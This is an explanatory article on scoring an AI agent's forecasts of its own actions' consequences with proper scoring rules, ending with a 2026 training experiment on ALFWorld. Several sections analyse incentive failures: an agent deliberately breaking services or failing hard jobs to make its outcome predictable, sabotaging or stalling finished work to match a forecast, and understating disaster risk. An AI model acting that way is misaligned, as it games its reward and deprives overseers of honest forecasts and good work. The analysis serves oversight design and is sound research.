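# Scoring an AI agent's forecasts of its actions' consequences against what happens

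## Consequence forecasts and the rules that score them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that does a job by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, and placing orders. A consequence forecast is the probability the agent states, before it acts, that its action will have a given effect. The overseer, the person or system supervising the agent, can read the forecast, approve or block the action, see what happens, and then reward the agent according to how well the stated probability matched the outcome. The reward is a number used in training to make highly rewarded behavior more common.

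Meteorologists and statisticians developed the formulas for that last step from 1950 onward to grade rain forecasters. They proved that under certain conditions a forecaster can do no better than to report honestly. Most of the difficulties in scoring an agent's forecasts arise because the agent is predicting the effects of something it is about to do, whereas a rain forecaster has no influence on the weather.

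### Why an overseer would ask

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer, or a program standing in for the overseer, rewards the agent based on what it did. This works only as far as the overseer can judge the action. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, describes this problem. The agent will try its best at what the overseer values if the reward is an efficient estimate of that value relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict which way the estimate will err. Such a reward is hard to provide even when the overseer is more capable than the agent. For example, an agent that has just read two hundred configuration files may have noticed that a billing job still writes to an old table, which an overseer skimming a one-page plan would miss.

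A consequence forecast avoids part of this problem because the overseer only has to recognize the outcome when it arrives, not follow the agent's reasoning. Seeing whether a website is up is much easier than auditing an argument that it will be. But the check comes after the action, so scoring cannot undo a bad action. At best, it trains the agent to give the overseer a more useful forecast the next time, before it acts.

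Suppose an agent that manages an online shop's servers proposes to migrate the customer database to a new version. It first states a probability of 0.8 that all services will pass their automatic health checks one hour after the migration. The overseer decides that a 20% chance of failure is tolerable early on a Sunday morning, and approves. An hour after the migration, the overseer uses the monitoring system's report to record $Y=1$ if every service passed and $Y=0$ if any failed. A formula then turns the pair (0.8, $Y$) into a reward. The overseer could not score a vague forecast such as "the services should be fine", because it doesn't specify an event, a time and a way of measuring the outcome.

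### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a reward. Many sensible-looking formulas give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they don't believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a US Weather Bureau paper, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "hedging" and "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather.

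The obvious formula rewards an agent for overstating its confidence. It sets the reward to 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated probability $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the migration agent believes the probability is 0.8, its expected reward is $0.8c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.6c$, which keeps rising until $c = 1$. The agent can therefore expect 0.68 if it reports its true belief and 0.80 if it claims certainty. An agent trained on this rule would learn to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

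A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximizes expected reward, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. An agent's "belief" can simply be the probability that best fits the information it has. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treats scores as rewards to maximize. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that much of the later literature treats them as penalties to minimize. Brier's score was also a penalty. In what follows, higher scores are always better.

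The Brier reward replaces the plain distance with its square:

$$R = 1-(c-Y)^2.$$

A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the services pass and 0.36 if one fails. For the expectation, let $p$ be the agent's true belief. With probability $p$ the squared gap is $(1-c)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $c^2$, so the expected squared gap is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2 \;=\; c^2-2pc+p \;=\; (c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

and the expected reward is

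$$E[R] = 1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2.$$

When success has probability $p$ and the agent reports $c$, the expected Brier reward is $1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when $c=p$, so the reward is strictly proper. At $p=0.8$, the honest report earns $1-0.16=0.84$ on average, while a report of 0.95 earns $0.84-0.0225=0.8175$. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this reward to train language-model agents to predict whether they will finish their tasks.

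In the four out of five migrations where the services pass, the exaggerated report scores higher than the honest one, 0.9975 against 0.96. The honest report has that small advantage on average only because it scores much higher in the fifth case, 0.36 against 0.0975. The difference between the two scores varies so much from one migration to the next that it would take a little over a hundred scored migrations for the honest report's average advantage to reach two standard errors. A proper scoring rule ensures that the honest report has the highest expected score, but not that training will produce honest reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, notes that under rewards of this kind, limited data, imperfect optimization, limited model capacity and a shift in conditions can each leave a trained model miscalibrated, so someone has to check its forecasts on fresh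 cases.

The other rule in common use is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred: $\ln c$ if $Y=1$ and $\ln(1-c)$ if $Y=0$. It is also strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that both rules are at work in public forecasting tournaments, the Brier score at Good Judgment Open and the logarithmic score at Metaculus. Here is what an agent with a true belief of 0.8 can expect from four different reports:

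| Report | 1 minus distance (improper) | Brier reward | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.8175 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Both proper rules give their highest expected score to the same forecast, but they penalize errors by different amounts. The difference is largest for rare events, which are often what an overseer worries about most. Suppose the true chance that the migration destroys customer records is 1%, and the agent says 0.1%. This tenfold understatement lowers the agent's expected score by 0.00008 under the Brier reward and by 0.014 under the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, a report of exactly zero has an expected score of minus infinity. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result of Schervish that explains the difference. Any proper rule for yes-or-no events is equivalent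 to a weighted collection of bets, one for each threshold at which somebody might change a decision. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1.

So the logarithmic score looks like the better choice for disasters, but it has no lower bound, which causes trouble in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, discusses a method that gives a language model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for misstated confidence. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. With a logarithmic penalty, giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence scores $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt averages $0.5-0.25=0.25$,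 which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

### The general form

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, stated a version in 1956, Leonard Savage gave another in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in general form. For a yes-or-no event, choose any convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that never bends downward. Then pay

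$$S(c,1)=G(c)+(1-c)\,G'(c),\qquad S(c,0)=G(c)-c\,G'(c),$$

where $G'$ is the slope. Every rule of this form is proper, and apart from some technical exceptions every proper rule has this form. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

The reason is easy to see on a graph, where reporting $c$ picks the line that touches the curve at $c$. The expected reward is that line's height at the true belief $p$. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the forecaster gets the full height of the curve at $p$ only by reporting $p$. For the Brier reward, the curve is $G(p)=1-p(1-p)$, and its height at 0.8 is 0.84. The line that touches it at 0.95 has slope 0.9, so its height at 0.8 is $0.9525-0.135=0.8175$, the same figure as before.

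The curve also gives the value of information. Suppose the agent could first rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. It gives a clean rehearsal a probability of 0.75. Its forecast for the migration would rise to 0.96 after a clean rehearsal and fall to 0.32 otherwise. The expected forecast is still 0.8, but the expected Brier reward rises from 0.84 to about 0.917. Because the curve is convex, better information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected reward.

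The agent may still skip rehearsals, since they take time and computation. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the 1956 paper addressed this problem by asking how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities and also performs the experiments his client would want done. The answer was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. A strictly proper rule chosen for convenience secures honesty and encourages some investigation, but not necessarily the right amount.

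### Predictability and honesty

The expected Brier reward is 1 minus two terms. The first, $(c-p)^2$, is the penalty for misreporting, which the forecaster controls completely. The second, $p(1-p)$, comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no report can reduce it. It is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain.

An honest forecaster therefore scores higher on average when the outcome is more predictable. An agent that restarts a routine service, and correctly gives it a 99% chance of coming back up, scores 0.9901 on average, while the honest migration agent scores 0.84. An agent that believes the restart has a 99% chance of success but reports 90% still averages 0.982. A ranking by average score would put this misreporting agent well above the honest migration agent, whose outcome is harder to predict.

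Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that weather forecasts' scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since some places and seasons are easier to forecast. Atmospheric scientists try to correct for this with skill scores. They take the forecaster's average score, subtract the average score of a reference forecast such as the historical frequency, and divide by the difference between a perfect forecast's score and the reference's. A skill score is reasonable to report but risky to use as a reward, because skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier version, though, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

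The uncertainty term gives an agent that can choose among actions a reason to prefer those with predictable consequences. A rain forecaster has no control over this term, and it never affects what the forecaster should say.

### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Good forecasting requires much more than calibration, though people often treat the two as the same.

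If eighty of a hundred migrations succeed, an agent that forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for each one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the overseer tell one migration from another. Suppose a second agent forecasts 0.95 for eighty of them, of which 76 succeed, and 0.2 for the other twenty, of which 4 succeed. It is also perfectly calibrated, and it has identified the twenty migrations that someone ought to stop. Its average Brier reward is 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the first agent, because it distinguishes the migrations likely to succeed from those likely to fail.

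Brier made the same comparison with ten actual forecasts, on occasions when it rained three times out of ten. On the present scale the forecasts averaged about 0.905, while saying 30% every time would have averaged 0.79. (Brier's original figures are 0.19 and 0.42. They are penalties, and they count each squared gap twice, once for rain and once for no rain.)

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the average squared gap into two parts that mirror the two terms above. They group the occasions by forecast. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each group's forecast and the frequency observed in that group. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes within the groups, which is low when occasions with the same forecast turn out alike. Their example is weather that alternates strictly between rain and no rain. Someone who says 50% every day is calibrated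 and has an average Brier reward of 0.75. Someone who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones is badly calibrated but averages 0.9375, because those forecasts perfectly separate the rainy days from the dry ones.

Wrong labels are also easier to fix than poor sorting. Foster and Hart prove that an outsider can correct them as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing. In the long run this removes the calibration penalty without losing the sorting. An overseer could do the same with an agent that habitually says 0.95 when it should say 0.8. The method can't add sorting to the forecasts of an agent that says 0.8 about everything.

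Good calibration does not prove that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomized procedure can produce calibrated forecasts of any sequence without knowledge of what generates it. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. An agent can improve its calibration just by learning its average success rate and forecasting that rate every time, so reported calibration gains from training are worth comparing with that baseline.

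### What the classical result assumes

The proof that honesty pays takes several things for granted that are so natural in weather forecasting that many authors never mention them.

One condition for scoring a forecast is that the overseer observes the outcome, whatever the forecast was. A rain gauge, for example, records whether it rained regardless of the forecast. But if the overseer reads the migration agent's forecast of 0.8 and blocks the migration, there is no outcome $Y$ to put into the formula. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) points to earlier work by Othman and Sandholm on this situation, in which a decision maker sees only the result of the decision taken.

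The forecaster must also care only about the score. Boutilier's example is a mayor who will move an outdoor ceremony to a private banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold, and who consults a forecaster related to the hall's owner. Under the Brier reward, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the gap between the report and the forecaster's belief, so small lies are penalized very little. If the threshold is 0.5 and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, reporting just over 0.5 lowers its expected reward by only about 0.01, and any kickback worth more than that makes lying worthwhile. An agent that also receives a task reward, given for getting the job done, has a similar stake in whether the overseer approves.

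Finally, the forecaster must have no influence over the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* as "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the one who pays. The forecast itself can influence the event. For example, an overseer who reads a forecast of 0.8 may put an engineer on call, which raises the chance of success above 0.8. The forecaster's actions can also influence the event. Unlike a weather forecaster, the migration agent has a great deal of this influence, because it proposes the migration, carries it out, and could have proposed something else.

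## When the forecaster also chooses the action

Suppose the migration agent's overseer rewards it only for accurate forecasts. The agent can run the migration, which has an 80% chance of leaving every service healthy, or delete a configuration file that the services need, which will certainly make them fail. If it runs the migration and honestly forecasts an 80% chance of success, its average Brier reward is 0.84. If it deletes the file and forecasts a 0% chance of success, its reward is 1, so the agent maximizes its reward by breaking the services.

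Both forecasts are honest, so the scoring rule still tests honesty. The problem is that the agent can reduce the uncertainty term, $p(1-p)$, by choosing a different action.

The effect is larger when a good action can turn out in many ways. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example using Brier's rule for several outcomes. The score is twice the stated probability of the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The best available action leads to one of $m$ equally likely outcomes, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast for the best action gives each outcome a probability of $1/m$ and scores $2/m - m(1/m)^2 = 1/m$. An honest forecast for the bad action scores $2-1=1$, which is ten times as high when there are ten possible outcomes for the best action.

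Other strictly proper rules have the same fault, though they don't necessarily favor failure over success. Under any of them, the expected reward for an honest forecast is a curve $G(p)$ that bends upward, so it is highest at an end, where the outcome is certain. The Brier and logarithmic curves are symmetric, so certain failure earns the same expected reward as certain success. An overseer can tilt the curve toward success by adding a task reward. The agent still does best by forecasting honestly, because the task reward doesn't depend on its forecast.

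### How much weight a forecast can carry

Let the task reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $w$ be the weight on the Brier reward. The agent receives

$$Y + w\left[1-(c-Y)^2\right],$$

and with an honest forecast it expects

$$p + w\left(1-p(1-p)\right).$$

The slope of this expression is $1-w+2wp$. At $p=0$ the slope is $1-w$, so $w$ must be at most 1 for the expected reward never to fall as $p$ rises. With a larger weight, an agent with a low $p$ can gain by lowering it further. The table shows the expected reward for an honest agent at two weights, and for an agent whose overseer instead adds the logarithmic score (in natural logarithms) to the task reward.

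| Chance of success | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.88 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.00 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 1.64 | 2.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At weight 2, certain failure gives an expected reward of 2.0, while a 20% chance of success gives 1.88. Certain failure gives a higher expected reward than any chance of success below 50%. For any weight $w$ above 1, this cutoff is $1-1/w$, so it is 75% at weight 4 and 90% at weight 10. An agent can nearly always find some way to fail for certain, such as submitting an empty file, so too high a weight would teach it to give up on hard jobs.

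In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the method discussed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The method gives a language model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty based on the model's stated confidence. This reward equals the weight-1 reward above minus a constant. They also worried that a model might learn to give answers certain to be wrong to keep its calibration penalty small. They proved that this reward gives the model no reason to do so, because when it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

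The proof also covers other rules. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer, and let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties that follow a forecast of $p$ when the answer turns out right and wrong. The better answer always pays at least as much if and only if

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every } p.$$

The left-hand side is how much larger the forecasting penalty is for being right than for being wrong, given that the agent forecast success with probability $p$. The task reward has to be big enough to make up for this difference, which is largest when the agent forecasts certain failure and then succeeds. For the Brier penalty, the difference is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is at most 1, so Damani and colleagues' reward, with $\lambda=1$, is exactly at the limit.

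For the logarithmic score the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite task reward is enough. At weight 1, certain failure beats every chance of success below about 65%. This range shrinks to chances below about 5% at weight 0.25, and below about one in eight thousand at weight 0.1, where it would hardly matter in practice. An overseer could also refuse forecasts outside the range from 1% to 99%, which bounds the penalty and makes any weight up to about 0.22 safe. However, this cap excludes the forecasts of rare disasters that made the logarithmic score attractive.

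Damani and colleagues' theorem compares different answers to a single question, but an agent also makes other choices, such as how to divide its time among several jobs. At weight 1, the expected Brier-plus-task reward is $1+p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success. Raising that chance from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Under the task reward alone, the two improvements would add equal amounts. The combined reward therefore gives the agent a reason to work on jobs that are already nearly certain to succeed and neglect difficult ones. Lower weights reduce this distortion. At weight 0.25, the two improvements add about 0.08 and 0.12.

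The theorem also assumes that the agent forecasts the same event that earns the task reward, but consequence forecasts are often about side effects. Suppose there are two ways to run the migration, each with a 90% chance of success. One has a 50% chance of causing an hour's outage, and the other is certain to cause it. If the overseer adds a Brier reward at weight 1 for the outage forecast, the agent expects $0.9+0.75=1.65$ from the first method and $0.9+1=1.9$ from the second. The agent prefers the second method at any positive weight, because nothing else in the reward distinguishes the two. The overseer has to penalize the agent for outages as well, and by the same calculation as before, the penalty must be at least as large as the weight on the outage forecast. The overseer needs to set such a penalty for every side effect whose forecast it wants to score.

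### Conduct after the forecast

An agent can still influence the outcome after making its forecast. Suppose an agent at weight 2 honestly forecasts a 20% chance of success, and then the job goes unexpectedly well. The reward would be $1+2(1-0.64)=1.72$ for finishing the job and $2(1-0.04)=1.92$ for ruining it. At weight 1, the rewards would be 1.36 and 0.96. The same condition keeps the agent from sabotaging its work and from choosing a hopeless action, since both depend on the extra penalty for succeeding after a pessimistic forecast.

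Economists and computer scientists studied this problem in people well before anyone trained language models on such rewards. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will ship may encourage sabotage. The researchers characterized all the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for acting against the interests of whoever pays, and called these rules principal-aligned. With $n$ participants, a principal-aligned mechanism can in the worst case cost on the order of $n$ times as much as an ordinary one, presumably because everyone who could do damage needs a stake in the good outcome.

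Delaying work to match a forecast is a milder and more common form of the problem. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a software worker who knows something about how long a task will take and also controls how fast it gets done. If the company scores predictions by squared error alone, a worker who predicted ten days and finishes in seven gets the best score by holding the finished work for three more days. The model also includes a manager, who hears what the worker knows and makes the official prediction. If the company scores both carelessly, they can agree on a padded prediction and then work slowly enough to meet it.

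Bacon and colleagues worked out which scores prevent all of this. The worker's score must never rise with the time taken, and neither may the worker's and manager's combined score. Each person's expected score must also be highest when the prediction is the honest average. For a task that cannot take more than 20 days, one suitable score is

$$-40t+2rt-r^2,$$

where $r$ is the predicted time and $t$ the actual time. (The company can add a constant so that people don't receive negative scores.) A worker who predicted ten days gets −240 for finishing in seven and −300 for stalling until the tenth. The reason is that each extra day changes the score by $-40+2r$, which is negative for any prediction under 20. The $-40t$ term acts as a task reward for speed, and it has to outweigh the strongest pull that the accuracy terms can exert toward delay, just as the task reward had to outweigh the Brier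 penalty for unexpected success.

They assume that a worker can pretend a finished task is unfinished but cannot pass off unfinished work as complete. An agent's overseer could not take that assumption for granted.

Some people who pay for forecasts want the forecasters to behave predictably. An electricity supplier or a shuttle bus operator can plan better if customers say in advance what they will do and then do it. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) studied agents who declare probabilities for their own future actions. They called a declaration self-fulfilling if the agent will still want to act in a way that matches it when the time comes. They proved that the agent's best declaration is always self-fulfilling if the payment follows a strictly proper scoring rule, and that any other payment rule fails for some agent.

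Their example is a worker who will photograph a place tomorrow, either by day or at night. She expects sun with probability 70%, cloud with 20% and rain with 10%. A daytime photograph is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, while a nighttime one is worth 0, 5 and 8. Suppose she plans to toss a coin if it is cloudy, and so declares an 80% chance of working by day. The spherical score, a strictly proper rule, scaled here to a maximum payment of 5, then pays her 4.85 if she works by day and 1.21 if she works at night. If it is cloudy, both photographs are worth 5 to her, so the higher payment leads her to work by day instead of tossing the coin. Her declaration is therefore not self-fulfilling. Her best plan is to work by day unless it rains, and to declare 90%.

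The payment can also change what she does. If the maximum payment is 10 instead of 5, her best plan is to work by day whatever the weather and to declare 100%. To be perfectly predictable, she gives up a nighttime photograph worth 8 whenever it rains, an average loss of 0.8. Oka and colleagues point out that some such loss is unavoidable, because only strictly proper rules guarantee self-fulfilling declarations, but that it can never exceed the maximum payment. A bus operator might be happy to pay for this predictability, but an overseer who wants the agent to choose the best action has less reason to be.

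### What an overseer can learn along with honest advice

The examples so far repair particular rules, but researchers have also asked more generally how much an overseer can learn by scoring forecasts without making the choice of action worse. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) showed that a decision maker with any of a broad class of preferences can get a single expert to recommend the action the decision maker prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what else the decision maker can give the expert a reason to reveal.

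In one model, a firm asks a better-informed expert to recommend an action and forecast its results. The firm follows the recommendation, observes the outcome, and pays the expert according to the forecast and the outcome. The firm's utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and the firm wants the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. A payment formula is a proper decision scoring rule if an honest recommendation with an honest forecast is among the expert's best options, whatever the expert believes about the available actions.

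They prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's results, namely its expected utility. It cannot strictly reward an honest report of how variable the results are, or of how likely one particular outcome is. (The firm can still score forecasts of things the action doesn't affect, such as evidence that it will see before acting.)

The migration example illustrates the proof. Let the utility be 10 if the migration succeeds, 5 if the old version stays in place, and 0 if the migration destroys customer records. The agent believes these outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, but it reports 1%, 98% and 1%. Both forecasts give an expected utility of 5.

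Under a proper decision scoring rule, honest forecasts for any two actions with the same expected utility must receive the same score on average. If the forecast for one action scored higher, the agent would still prefer that action after it became very slightly worse for the overseer than the other, and would then give bad advice. So an honest forecaster expects the same score, $K$, from any action with an expected utility of 5.

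Now imagine an action for which the report of 1%, 98% and 1% would be true. It is equivalent to a lottery with a 4% chance of running the real migration and a 96% chance of leaving the old version in place for certain. The report would earn $K$ on average over this lottery. It can't earn more than $K$ in either branch, because an honest forecast for that branch earns $K$ and no report does better. The average can therefore equal $K$ only if the report earns $K$ in both branches, including the one with the real migration. So the agent loses nothing by describing a 25% risk of destroying the records as a 1% risk.

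What the overseer can still do is reward accuracy about expected utility. If the agent reports an expected utility of $m$ and the outcome has utility $y$, the simplest such rule for positive utilities pays

$$m\,y-\frac{m^2}{2}.$$

If the agent reports $m$ for an action whose true expected utility is $\mu$, its expected score is $\mu^2/2-(m-\mu)^2/2$. For an action with an expected utility of 6, the expected score is 18 if the agent reports 6 and 17.5 if it reports 5. An action with a certain utility of 4 scores 8 if reported accurately, so the first action has the higher expected score however unpredictable its outcome is.

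Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as a sale of shares in the overseer's project. Each share pays the realized utility $y$. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching $m$ when the agent has bought $m$ shares. An agent that expects a utility of 6 keeps buying until the price reaches 6, so it buys six shares for a total of 18. The overseer can infer the agent's expectation from the number of shares it buys, and an agent that owns shares wants the project to go well. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, edge cases aside, every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the agent shares at a price that does not depend on the action and never falls as the agent buys more. McCarthy's proposal to sell the weatherman his client's business was an early version of this idea.

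An important restriction is that the agent must never be able to short-sell, that is, to take a position that pays off if the project does badly. This also explains the weight threshold. Expanding the task reward plus $w$ times the Brier reward gives

$$w-wc^2+(1-w+2wc)\,Y,$$

where the expression in brackets is the number of shares in success that the agent holds after forecasting $c$. At weight 1 it holds $2c$ shares, and the whole formula is twice Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule plus a constant. Damani and colleagues later arrived at the same rule from the problem of calibrating language models. At weight 2 the agent holds $4c-1$ shares, which is a negative number for any forecast below 25%. An agent with such a forecast has in effect bet against its own work.

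Decision scoring rules have a considerable drawback for an overseer who wants consequence forecasts. The overseer must first specify how good each outcome is, or at least commit to a way of grading outcomes afterwards that the agent can predict. A harm that the grades leave out affects neither the agent's choice nor its reward. Consequence forecasts were appealing partly because an overseer could read a list of likely effects and form its own view of them. Under these rules, the overseer has reason to trust only one number, which already combines all the effects.

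An exception arises when the overseer distinguishes only two outcomes, because the expected utility then determines the probability. An overseer that cared only whether the customer records survive could elicit the exact probability that they do. But an agent with those incentives would choose whichever action is safest for the records, and would probably never migrate the database.

### A bonus smaller than the gap between actions

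Oesterheld and Conitzer's result requires the rule to work whatever the agent believes, including when two actions are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues found a partial exception for an overseer who can rule such cases out. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the overseer knows that the expected utilities of any two available actions differ by more than some amount $\Delta$. The overseer can then reward the agent with the realized utility plus $\Delta$ times a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. This forecast bonus is never more than $\Delta$, so it cannot make up for the utility lost by choosing a worse action. When the agent takes the best action, an honest forecast gives it a strictly higher expected reward than any other forecast. The forecast can give each outcome its own probability, including the destruction of the records.

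The result also requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the choice of action. Boeken and colleagues suggest using it for decisions about whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign, where the overseer may be confident that the two options differ a good deal.

However, the incentive for honesty is weak. Suppose migrating now has an expected utility of 0.8, postponing has 0.6, and the overseer sets the bonus at 0.15 times the Brier reward for a forecast of whether the records will be lost. An agent that believes the risk is 5% but reports 1% loses an average of $0.15\times0.04^2=0.00024$ in reward. This is much smaller than the ordinary variation in reward between migrations, so training might never correct the misreporting.

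Knowing the gap is also difficult when an agent writes its own commands. The agent can start the same migration a minute later or change a setting that barely matters, and each variant is a new action with nearly the same expected utility. If the gap is smaller than the overseer thought, the damage is still limited. Honest Brier rewards always average between 0.75 and 1, so a bonus of 0.15 can make the agent give up at most a quarter of 0.15, or 0.0375, in expected utility. An overseer who knows nothing about the gap could reasonably accept that loss for one forecast. But the losses can add up, and forty forecasts with the same bonus could together outweigh the whole range of utilities from 0 to 1.

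## Experiments that reward agents for predicting their own effects

Even when a theorem shows which behavior earns the most reward, training may not produce it. In 2026, several groups trained language-model agents partly on how well they predicted the results of their own actions. Most of these groups wanted to make agents better at their jobs rather than to keep an overseer informed, and only Hathidara asked the agents for probabilities.

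### A success forecast at every step

In October 2026, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to forecast its own success in text-based environments. In the main one, ALFWorld, the agent gets a household job, such as putting a knife on a side table, and moves around and handles objects by choosing text commands. After each command, it also writes a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the agent earns a Brier reward for each number, based on whether the whole attempt succeeded.

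Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent tries the same task several times, here six, and attempts that earn more than the group's average are reinforced. The Brier reward has a weight of 1 relative to the task reward. At any higher weight, an agent could gain by failing on purpose. A control agent received the task reward and a small reward for writing its confidence in the right format, but no reward for the accuracy of that confidence.

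The main measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the agent was more confident at a random step from the successful attempts than at a random step from the failed ones, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for an agent that guesses and 1 for an agent whose confidence always separates success from failure. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so an agent that halved all its probabilities would keep the same AUROC. Calibration therefore needs its own measure, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap across ten bins of forecasts between the mean forecast in a bin and the share of successes in it.

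The table gives results on 128 ALFWorld tasks that the agent had not trained on. The last column is the range across four variants of the forecast reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Format control | Forecast rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all steps | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.742–0.799 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
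| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| AUROC within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |

The large fall in calibration error, from 0.42 to below 0.12, is weak evidence of foresight. Successful attempts end early while failed ones can run to the limit of 30 steps, so only about 5% of all steps belong to a successful attempt. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. As Hathidara points out, much of the improvement comes from the agent learning the average success rate. The average Brier reward rose from 0.75 to about 0.95, but an agent that always forecast 5% would also have earned about 0.95. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belong to successful attempts, the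 trained agents earned between 0.843 and 0.863, and a constant forecast of 20% would have earned 0.84.

Some of the remaining calibration error may come from the reward itself. Two of the four variants add a bonus of $0.4c(1-c)$ to keep the stated probability $c$ away from 0 and 1, and with this bonus the Brier reward is no longer proper. Under the simpler of these two variants, an agent that believes the chance of success is $p$ earns the most by reporting

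$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4}.$$

That is 18% when the true chance is 5%, and 71% when it is 80%. The agent trained on this reward ended with an average confidence of 16%, so it may have been overconfident because the reward favored overconfidence. The other two variants replace this bonus with one for differing from the group's average forecast, which isn't proper either. Their calibration errors were about 0.05.

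A step's position in the attempt also predicts the outcome, because late steps mostly belong to failures. Ranking steps from earliest to latest, ignoring the agent's confidence, gives an AUROC of at least 0.81 over all steps, higher than any trained agent's. This baseline drops to 0.5 in the first three steps, so the agents' scores on those steps are better evidence that they have learned something.

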